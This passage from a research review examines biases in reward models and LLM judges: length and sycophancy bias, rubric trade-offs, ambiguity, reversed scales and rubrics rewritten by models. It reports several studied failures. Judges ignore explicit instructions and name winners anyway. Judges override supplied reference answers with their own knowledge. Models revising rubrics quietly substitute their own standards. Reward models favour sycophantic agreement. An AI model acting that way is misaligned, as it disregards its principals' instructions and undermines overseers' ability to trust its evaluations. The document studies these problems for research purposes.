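The length result shows how correcting a bias can create a new one. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, but several of those models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

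To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested each reward model only on questions it got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the strongest model on this test still favoured it about 24% of the time, and another recent model did so 58% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement didn't solve the problem, because agreeing with a user is often correct. If the reward model represents agreement and correctness along overlapping directions, deleting one also removes part of the other.

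Model style was less strongly correlated with reward, at only about 0.1 on average. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual language models. In training, a model might therefore gain reward just for sounding familiar.

The successful edits had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average score fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty edit. A statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is generous because the five best models on the leaderboard were only about 5 points apart.

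The effect of an edit also depends on its strength and on the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers attached confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the labels each reward model preferred and the answers' correctness. For one model, removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01. For another model, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

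### Choosing which edits to make

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, address the choice of strength and the choice of bias. Their method leaves the internal state alone and changes the weights in the final layer. For a given direction, this amounts to the same thing, because:

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

BiasReducer differs mainly in how it finds each direction, how far it edits and which biases it addresses. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

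BiasReducer begins by training a sparse autoencoder with one coordinate reserved for each attribute. Measurements such as word counts, together with rewrites that increase or decrease an attribute, teach each coordinate what to track. The method then finds the direction C in the internal state that varies with each coordinate, and edits the weights:

w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

With λ = 1, the reward no longer depends on that direction. With λ = 0.5, half the dependence remains, and with λ = 1.5, the dependence reverses at half its original strength. For each attribute, BiasReducer uses the λ that changes rewards most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by no more than 2 percentage points.

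For each new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the rewards and how much each edit would change them. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred. One version applies only the top edit, and the other combines up to four.

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer on five reward models. With up to four edits, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Training the same models further with an existing debiasing method raised the averages to 56.8%, 37.6% and 71.6%, although it beat BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

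The large gain on Arena-StyleConflict needs careful interpretation because the benchmark can't detect overcorrection. In each of its 1,000 pairs, one response is at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted, and people chose the shorter one. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would therefore score 100%. For the smallest of the five reward models, setting λ to 1 for length, the top-ranked attribute, improved accuracy by 4.0 points, while the stronger edit that BiasReducer selected improved it by 16.4. Most of that gain therefore came from pushing the reward model past neutrality. The 2-point limit on ordinary pairs offers some protection against overcorrection.

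The results also complicate the claim that sycophancy resists linear edits. The sycophancy edit alone improved one reward model by 11.0, 11.5 and 3.1 points on the three benchmarks but slightly worsened another on all three. These averages don't separate helpful from harmful agreement, so they don't show that BiasReducer avoided the trade-off Fein and colleagues found.

### Training against a repaired reward model

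A repaired reward model matters mostly for its effect on the models trained with it, and few of these studies tested that effect. Sodhi and colleagues leave training with edited rubrics to future work, and He and colleagues tested their repaired reward models only on benchmarks. Fein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem in a set. The length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but they did not train a model on the edited rewards.

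Liu and colleagues trained each of two small language models using GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the edited version. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Trained model | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Too verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
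| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original reward model made both language models wordier, and the edit prevented most or all of this without lowering judged quality. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because, with 100 prompts, the difference is only about four answers for Qwen and about eight for Llama. The experiment also covers only one reward model, and the judge is a grader that may have unstated criteria too.

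The judge's instructions also covered unsupported confidence, but the published results omit it. This gap matters because Lamparth and colleagues observed overconfidence after penalising length. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that overcorrects or shifts the problem to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set.

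A repaired reward model can do well on a test set and still fail in training, because training changes the responses it scores. Suppose the confident answers in the test set are mostly correct. A reward model that still overvalues confidence will do well on that test. A model trained against it can then learn to state guesses confidently, and the test set contains too few confident guesses to reveal the problem.

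Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend testing a repair on at least two language models, using the repaired reward model either to train them or to select among their answers, and reporting changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. The BiasReducer experiment, published later, comes close to this standard, but its main omission is that it doesn't report changes in confidence.

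## When a rubric does not settle the verdict

An LLM judge works from written criteria, which should leave less room for unwritten criteria like those that reward models learn. But written criteria can conflict, and the rubric may not rank them, as with helpfulness and concision in the refund example. A judge may also struggle to score a single criterion, because a word such as "harmful" or "concise" has more than one reasonable meaning.

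### Criteria that conflict

Pan and colleagues illustrate the first problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A offers two options, walking or the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each response passes two.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
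| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric contains no weights, so it is compatible with both results.

To work out when a rubric does settle a comparison, Pan and colleagues consider every weighting it allows, which they call the admissible weightings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the developer can set further limits, such as a minimum weight for safety. For each criterion, x is +1 if A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. A's lead over B, or the utility difference, is then:

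w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ

A's lead over B varies with the weighting, and its lowest and highest values under the admissible weightings form an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every admissible weighting, and if it is all below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric doesn't justify naming either as the winner. If the two weightings in the table give the lowest and highest leads, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40.

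If the developer now decides that the first two criteria together deserve at least 60% of the weight, A's lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins. Adding a limit like this can settle an undecided comparison, but it can't reverse a settled one, because a response that wins under every allowed weighting still wins when fewer weightings are allowed.

Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise that the verdict requires, such as the 60% minimum. The term describes only the verdict, not what the judge computed or intended.

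Equal weighting is also a premise, though it may look neutral. It produces a tie in the travel example. If the developer added a fifth criterion for answering in one sentence, B would probably win by three criteria to two, even though nobody had decided that brevity mattered more than choice.

### How often judges name a winner anyway

To test judges for this behaviour, researchers need pairs of answers whose correct score on each criterion is certain. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as comparing numbers and converting units, whose answers a program can check. The criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. One task asks whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers in the pair are correct, but only answer A includes both required supporting facts, and only answer B stays within nine words.

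The main test has 4,200 pairs of responses. In 2,566 of them, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the responses are equal on every criterion, and in the other 1,345, the criteria conflict.

The judges in this test received a list showing which response, if either, each criterion favoured, but not the responses themselves. They also received a rule for turning the list into a verdict. Under this rule, called strict Pareto, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflict, the judge must answer "underdetermined". The prompt also banned inferring weights for the criteria and deciding by majority vote.

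Six open-weight models (which anyone can download), running without a reasoning step, named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. They made no mistakes on the other pairs.

Those percentages measure how often the models broke an explicit instruction that judges don't usually get. Pan and colleagues also used an ordinary prompt that showed the answers, asked which was better overall and allowed a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, the same models named a winner 97% to 100% of the time. These verdicts broke no rule, but each depended on a trade-off that the rubric didn't contain.

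To find out what determined the winners in the main test, the researchers reran it with the labels A and B swapped. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, and in every one it chose the response that was better on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule. The 577 cases cover only 282 distinct pairs, because several models often made the same choice on the same pair.

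Majority voting explains the stable choices, but only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts in the original order were stable. Many of the others depended on position. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, chose whichever response was labelled A in both orders on 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Mistral-Small-24B, the model with the lowest rate, named a winner only when the response with the majority was also labelled A. The models therefore used at least two unstated criteria, sometimes together.

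### Judges that reason first

Letting the models reason before answering almost eliminated the violations. Pan and colleagues tested three open-weight models on every possible combination of five criterion results, with several formats and repeated runs. The models named a winner in only 2 of the 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted. They also got all 3,402 judgments on the other combinations right, so they weren't deferring every time. In one of the two errors, the model's reasoning included the four-to-one split, but the model still chose the option that most criteria favored.

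A short program could apply the rule perfectly, but a judge in ordinary use has to score the responses itself and seldom receives a rule for conflicts. Pan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the text of 200 conflicting pairs from TradeoffBench, with each pair shown in both orders.

With the strict Pareto rule in its prompt, GPT-6.1-sol named no winners in 400 judgments. The researchers then removed the rule and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, still allowing the answer "underdetermined". The model now named a winner in 176 judgments (44%), although its own comparisons showed a conflict in every one. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it stated no premise that would justify the choice.

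How often it named a winner depended on how the criteria split:

| Criteria favouring each response | Judgments | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the split was uneven and the model named a winner, it chose the response with more criteria in its favour. It seems to have treated a clear majority as enough to decide and an even split as a reason to defer. This approach treats a wrong answer to the question as no worse than a missing keyword, though many people would find it sensible.

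The 29.8% figure depends partly on the format, because the prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of the 119 outputs contained only the comparisons and the verdict. GPT-6.1-sol explained itself more often on responses to real requests from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. When it had no rule for conflicts, it reported a conflict in 37 judgments, named a winner in 36 of them, and stated the premise behind its choice in 29 of those 36.

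### Conflicts that disappear during scoring

A judge can also follow the strict Pareto rule perfectly and name a winner where people see a conflict. For 23 of the MultiPref pairs in this test, all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted and on which response each criterion favoured. Pan and colleagues gave the rule to four reasoning judges and had them score the criteria themselves. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid outputs. The three open-weight judges did so in 54%, 76% and 86% of theirs.

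All of these verdicts followed the rule, given the judge's own scores. In each case, the judge had scored one response at least as high as the other on every criterion, which left no conflict to resolve. A developer who checked only whether the verdicts matched the scores would find no errors.

The people's overall choices on these 23 pairs also show that the three criteria alone couldn't have determined the winner. On seven pairs, people who agreed on which side each criterion favored chose opposite winners, and on four of those, even people who gave identical scores did so. On the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict, nobody chose opposite winners.

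### Supporting a verdict and matching a person

Pan and colleagues propose checking three requirements separately. A verdict has specification support if every admissible weighting produces the same winner. If the rubric leaves the winner open, explicit completion means declaring an extra premise and deriving the winner from it. Target agreement means the verdict matches the choice of the person whose judgment the grader is supposed to predict.

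A verdict can satisfy the first requirement and fail the third. To show this, the researchers removed the LLM judge and applied the strict Pareto rule directly to the MultiPref annotators' scores. They predicted each annotator's overall choice twice, once from that annotator's own criterion scores and once from the average scores of the other three. On 2,707 comparisons that both methods could decide, the annotator's own scores gave the wrong winner 16 times (0.6%), while the others' scores did so 780 times (28.8%).

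Averaging wasn't the cause, since using a single other annotator's scores on a slightly smaller set still gave an error rate of 29.9%. The 0.6% may be artificially low, because someone who has already formed an overall preference could adjust the individual scores to fit it. But the comparison still shows that the error rate depends heavily on whose scores go into the rule. An LLM judge uses its own scores, so its verdicts can be fully consistent with the rubric and still differ from those of the people it stands in for.

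Explicit completion also has a drawback, which the researchers measured on HUMAINE. In this dataset, people compared language models on four criteria: task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety. Strict Pareto could decide 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. When the person had also chosen an overall winner, the rule's verdict differed from that choice 0.9% of the time.

Pan and colleagues then added the premise that each criterion must carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A wins by at least 0.60 to 0.40, because B's criterion can carry no more than 40%. If two favour A, one favours B and one is tied, A only draws in the worst case, at 0.40 each, so the comparison stays open. The premise therefore settled only the three-to-one conflicts, which added 756 verdicts and raised coverage by 2.5 percentage points. The new verdicts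 differed from the person's choice 3.9% of the time.

A second version let trust and safety carry up to 55% of the weight. A response that was better on the other three criteria could then lose by 0.45 to 0.55, so the rule deferred whenever trust and safety was the only opposing criterion. This withdrew 238 of the 756 added verdicts and avoided 14 errors. Developers can see the 55% limit and lower it if they think it is too high.

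People may find it hard to write down limits like these, so Pan and colleagues also tried deriving them from choices that MultiPref annotators had made, using up to four choices per person. For two of the 80 annotators, no set of weights could explain the choices. For the rest, the derived weights settled 110 more comparisons. These verdicts were wrong in 15.1% of the cases where the annotator had named an overall winner, so weights derived from a person's past choices can still predict the next one poorly.

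### Words with several readings

These calculations take the criterion scores as given, but a judge first has to decide what each criterion means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Many criteria have both problems. A judge that takes "harmful" to mean emotionally harmful still has to decide how upsetting a response must be to count.

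Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model picks one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion and argument people would normally use to settle the meaning.

The refund example involves a trade-off only if "concise" means short. If it means free of unnecessary words, the two replies may be equally concise, in which case the longer one wins under strict Pareto. Someone reading the judge's list of scores wouldn't see that it had chosen between these two meanings.

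Requiring a judge to answer yes or no also hides borderline cases. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that a law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case, because some of its passages allude to such acts. If the results showed only a yes or a no for each book, a librarian couldn't tell the doubtful cases from the clear ones.

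Choosing a meaning can also involve a value judgment. If a manager asks for the most "qualified" candidate, a model might rank applicants by productivity, leadership or how well they would fit the team. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for cases where the model substitutes its own standard for the user's and presents the result as neutral. They cite research in which models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some plausible conceptions of fairness require recognising those differences. If a rubric item requires a response to be "unbiased", the judge likewise has to choose which conception of fairness to apply.

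Researchers disagree about how to respond when judges read a criterion differently. In one experiment, a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models, and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran the experiment treated this mainly as inconsistency, and proposed more precise rules or limits on how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, think the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions. They think unanimity could be more troubling, because it would give the impression that only one reading was correct.

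If they are right, a developer can't show that a criterion is clear by checking that several LLM judges agree on it. The judges may have learned the same interpretation from similar training data.

The paper's argument is conceptual. It gives examples but does not measure how often graders collapse ambiguity or how much harm results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. Human graders do the same, but the researchers see three differences: one model can apply the same reading to a huge number of cases, people tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or appeals procedure.

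### Deferring or filling the gap

Pan and colleagues treat deferral as a valid result, so the judge should leave a comparison open if nobody supplies a trade-off. When the researchers applied a simple majority count to HUMAINE, the conflicts that the 20%-to-40% premise couldn't settle made up 8% of the verdicts but 54% of the cases where the count chose the opposite winner from the person. Sending those comparisons to a human reviewer would focus the effort where errors are more common, although the study didn't test whether reviewers would correct them.

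Deferral also has drawbacks. A benchmark needs results, and a comparison without a winner provides no signal for preference training. People also write short rubrics because they expect a competent grader to understand what they left out.

The HUMAINE results give this second position some support. In 2,725 conflicts, one response was better on more criteria and the person named an overall winner. Subtracting the strict Pareto errors from the majority-count errors shows that the person chose the response that was better on more criteria in 89% of these conflicts. A judge that settled them by counting criteria would therefore usually have been right, at least if it had scored the criteria as that person did. The MultiPref results suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

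*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could fill gaps in rubrics, as teachers routinely do. It used essays from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students had to write a persuasive letter about a minimum wage increase that might encourage automation, arguing against either a tax or a ban on automation. The public rubric required, in general terms, correct concepts, critical thinking and an explanation suited to the audience. The instructor also had 20 private criteria, such as identifying the minimum wage as a price floor and explaining that automation and labour are substitutes.

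The models received the public rubric and the course content and wrote feedback on 100 essays. The researchers converted each model's feedback into yes-or-no answers on the 20 private criteria and compared these with answers extracted from the instructor's feedback. The scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 9.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 35.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

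The models may have scored low partly because they were poor at finding errors in the essays, and not only because they couldn't guess the private criteria. Ruan and colleagues didn't check this by repeating the test with the private rubric in the prompt. They did give GPT-4o the full rubric on another task, writing a statement of facts for a legal case. Its score rose from 6.2 to 32.5, a large improvement but still a poor result.

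Some of the private criteria are also easier for a grader to infer than others. Someone who knows economics and has read the syllabus could reasonably expect an essay to mention price floors. But another private criterion requires students to propose their own solution to the minimum wage problem, which the public rubric doesn't mention. A third requires them to state that firms' production costs are lower after the increase, although another refers to rising input prices. This may be a mistake in the published list, but a grader who knows economics well would be right not to infer it.

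Filling gaps is therefore most defensible when the missing criterion follows from knowledge that the grader and the rubric's author share. When it depends on the author's preferences, such as how much concision matters in the refund example, the grader can only guess, and a developer needs to know what the guess was. Models can include this information in their outputs. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the human criterion scores for the MultiPref conflicts without specifying the trade-off, it chose a winner in 36 of 45 valid outputs and included its premise every time.

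When a judge states the premise behind its verdict, someone reading the evaluation can challenge the verdict. This helps less in reinforcement learning, where the update uses only the score, not the explanation. To control which trade-off the model learns, the developer has to choose the premise before the judge starts scoring.

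## When a grader misreads, overrides or misremembers its rubric

A grader can also go wrong when the rubric determines the verdict, by applying a criterion other than the written one. Sometimes the written criterion is in the prompt, but the grader follows habits or knowledge from training instead, or reads the criterion differently because of the others in the prompt. In other cases the grader doesn't have the original wording, because a model has rewritten it or because the grader has to work from memory.

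### Renumbering the levels

A rating scale can be reversed without changing its descriptions, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor instead of the other way round. A judge that works from the descriptions should reach the same assessment either way and write a different number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* on 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

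Reversed scores on the five-point scale were converted back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that gives a good summary 4 on the ordinary scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If the judge scores as though the scale were not reversed and writes 4 again, that score converts to 2.

Judges also change some of their scores when the prompt stays the same. The researchers therefore ran the ordinary rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. The deficit is how far agreement falls below that baseline when the scale is reversed. These are the results for four of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries:

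| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score on the reversed scale | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma repeats its own scores almost perfectly, so the reversal accounts for far more of its changes than of GPT-5.4's. Without the baseline, the two models would look equally reliable.

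The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. The largest was 33 points, for Gemma on MT-Bench, where a ten-point scale leaves more room for disagreement. GPT-5.4 ranged from 0 on one benchmark to 15.5 on MT-Bench, so even a stronger judge can be affected. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a bigger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

These results show that the numbering influences the assessment, but they don't show which of the two scores is right. Most rubrics give high numbers to good work, so the judge's habit of treating high numbers as good usually matches the written scale. The habit would do more damage on a scale where a high number is bad, such as one that rates the severity of an error.

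On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the source text supports the summary) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges depend less on their own standards when they can check a criterion against a text. But GPT-5.4 had its largest deficit on consistency, and safety was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark, although its rubrics were fairly explicit.

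They also propose scoring each response in both directions and averaging the results. This brought judges closer to human ratings than a single ordinary score did in 13 of 14 tests. But averaging any two scores tends to reduce noise. Across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, averaging scores from opposite directions never clearly beat both same-direction averages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from scoring each response twice.

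### Reversing the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the criterion but kept the response the same. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They first found that a classifier could often predict a judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

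To separate the two explanations, the researchers sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote one criterion per conversation to reverse its meaning, and the researchers inspected the rewrites. The judge's verdict should then have switched between met and unmet, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with Llama's.

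The same judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced both figures. It is a small model from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about the judges developers use now.

Some of the apparent failures may also be correct verdicts. Of the 832 verdicts on Gemma's answers that didn't flip when the criterion was reversed, 824 were "not met" both times, as were 646 of 677 for Llama. The judge may tend to answer no, but an answer can also fail to meet either version of a criterion. For example, if the criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed version is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so both negative verdicts would be correct. Checking that the meaning has been reversed doesn't exclude such cases. The experiment also had no repeated run to show how often this judge's verdicts change by chance.

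In a companion test, Mistral wrote two responses to the same criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the opposite in 17.8%. If Mistral's responses were as intended, this judge often misapplies even ordinary criteria, so its failure on reversed criteria may reflect general weakness more than a specific tendency to ignore the wording.

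### Overriding a reference answer

Better evidence about stronger judges comes from tests that change the reference answer. When a judge is told to accept an answer only if it matches the reference, the reference is effectively the criterion. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether 13 judges followed them. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. After the swap, the judge should reject the first and accept the second.

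In one version, the researchers drew the replacements at random from other answers of the same type, such as another person's name. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this had very different effects on different judges:

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
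| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that ignored the replacement and graded from its own knowledge would get both candidates wrong and score 0%, while a judge that rejected both would score 50%. GPT-4o seems closer to the second, since the researchers found that judges often rejected candidates that matched the replacement, and that the largest losses were on those candidates.

These judges could compare an answer with a reference, but they lost accuracy when the reference conflicted with their own answers. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the replacement reference. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, although Qwen did much better with its built-in reasoning mode.

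GPT-5's small loss suggests that newer judges are much better at following the reference. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge over the reference in a set of only 50 judged examples, and it suggests that the problem may grow with stronger models. That suggestion is based on how GPT-5.2 handled other conflicts between a supplied text and its own knowledge, which is less direct evidence than Lee and colleagues' test of GPT-5 as a judge.

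If the reference contains a mistake, a judge that overrides it may keep a correct answer from being marked wrong. But a mistaken reference can look just like one that records a recent change. If a shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, a judge that assumes 30 is normal might pass a reply that breaks the new policy. It would be safer for the judge to grade by the reference and report the disagreement separately.

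### Other criteria in the same prompt

A judge can also read a criterion differently depending on what else is in the rubric. Some systems avoid this by judging each criterion in a separate call, but one call for the whole rubric is cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods and uses the term "rubric interference" for a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria.

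On HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per response, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. The second figure is much lower because a single differing verdict rules out a full match. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match about 30% of the time.

Random variation explains little of this. Repeated evaluations with unchanged criteria agreed at least 98% of the time. By the same calculation, 98% agreement would leave all ten verdicts unchanged for about 82% of responses.

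The researchers also varied the number of criteria, shuffled their order and added criteria from unrelated conversations. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions, shuffling changed at least one score in 74% of Qwen3-14B's evaluations. Longer rubrics distorted scores more. When Qwen3-32B judged criteria together, its scores differed from those it gave when judging each criterion separately by an average of 0.20 with two criteria and 0.36 with eight, on a scale from 0 to 4.

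In one example, the response filled a blank in a sentence about business ethics with a plausible term but no citation. In separate calls, Qwen3-14B gave it 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a single call, the scores were 4, 2 and 4. The judge wrote in the separate calls that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and in the single call that the response offered no factual evidence at all. The total was 10 both times, so a developer who looked only at totals would have missed the change.

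The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to evaluate criteria together as it does separately. It needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge evaluates a response on all the criteria in one call. The order is random, and the list sometimes includes unrelated criteria.
2. A program separates the judge's analysis of each criterion from the verdicts and formatting.
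3. A second copy of the judge, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt and computes a probability for every word.
4. An update moves the judge's own word probabilities towards the teacher's. A second term in the loss keeps the verdicts and formatting stable.

The teacher is a running average of the judge's earlier versions. After each step, the teacher's new parameters are 99.9% of its old ones plus 0.1% of the judge's, so it changes slowly and gives the judge a steady target.

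With SARA, the share of ResearchQA responses on which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched rose from 22% to 59%. The method didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share stayed at 36%.

More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench criteria when it judged them together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. SARA uses the separate verdicts as the standard for training, and afterward Qwen3-8B's agreement when judging the criteria together fell to 73.1%. The same measure rose slightly for the other three judges. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can provide useful context, which their method can't distinguish from harmful interference.

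All four judges in that experiment were Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 models, and newer judges may be less susceptible. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Claude models answered the same yes-or-no questions in shorter and longer checklists. Changing the length changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, while rerunning the same checklist changed 0% to 3.2%. The questions were mostly concrete, though, so the task may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

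### When a model rewrites the rubric

Asgari and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model revises the rubric before the judge receives it. Developers often ask a model to check a rubric for gaps and ambiguous wording. The researchers tested this practice on reports about the security of 12 simulated cloud systems. They had created the systems, so they knew what security problems each contained and which reports were correct. The judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

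The researchers started from two rubrics. They wrote the first by hand, and it passed 97.2% of 36 correct reports. A model drafted the second, which was revised once using 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail". The second rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the rubric's author hadn't anticipated.

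Claude models then revised both rubrics over four rounds, with instructions to look for ambiguity, gaps, questions another judge might misread, and flaws no question would catch.

| Revision | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
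| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, same number of questions | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict because the models added requirements. After four rounds, Opus's version had 13 questions about how to fix the problems, up from one, although the reports only had to identify them. A report must pass every question, so small errors add up. If ten questions each independently fail 5% of correct reports, only about 60% of correct reports pass.

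The rubric learned from labels became too lenient about omissions. Opus usually deleted the open question, which it called "the vague completeness check" in one note. Sonnet kept the question but replaced its open wording with a list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question. The researchers conclude that in both cases the models moved the rubric towards their own idea of a good report.

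To work out what the models had removed, the researchers divided the credit for each failed report equally among the questions that failed it, so if two questions failed a flawed report, each received half. A question that was the only one to fail a flawed report had made a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report pass. The models mostly deleted useful questions. Of the 186 they deleted, 78 had made at least one unique catch, and only two had wrongly failed a correct report.

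The labels in this experiment reflect the researchers' own view of the task, and someone might reasonably want a security report to include advice on fixing the problems. But the same drift occurred against other people's labels. On RAGTruth, where annotators had marked whether responses were faithful to their sources, two rounds of revision by Opus lowered the pass rate for faithful responses from 71.4% to 48.2%. On SummEdits, a similar test with summaries, the rate fell from 78.4% to 58.8%. When Opus could only delete or merge questions, the SummEdits rate still fell to 70.6%, because some merged questions became more demanding.

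A developer who checked only whether the judge followed its current rubric would miss this kind of drift. Three Claude judges agreed on 98.6% to 99.5% of verdicts when applying the same rubrics, so they seem to have followed the revised text closely.

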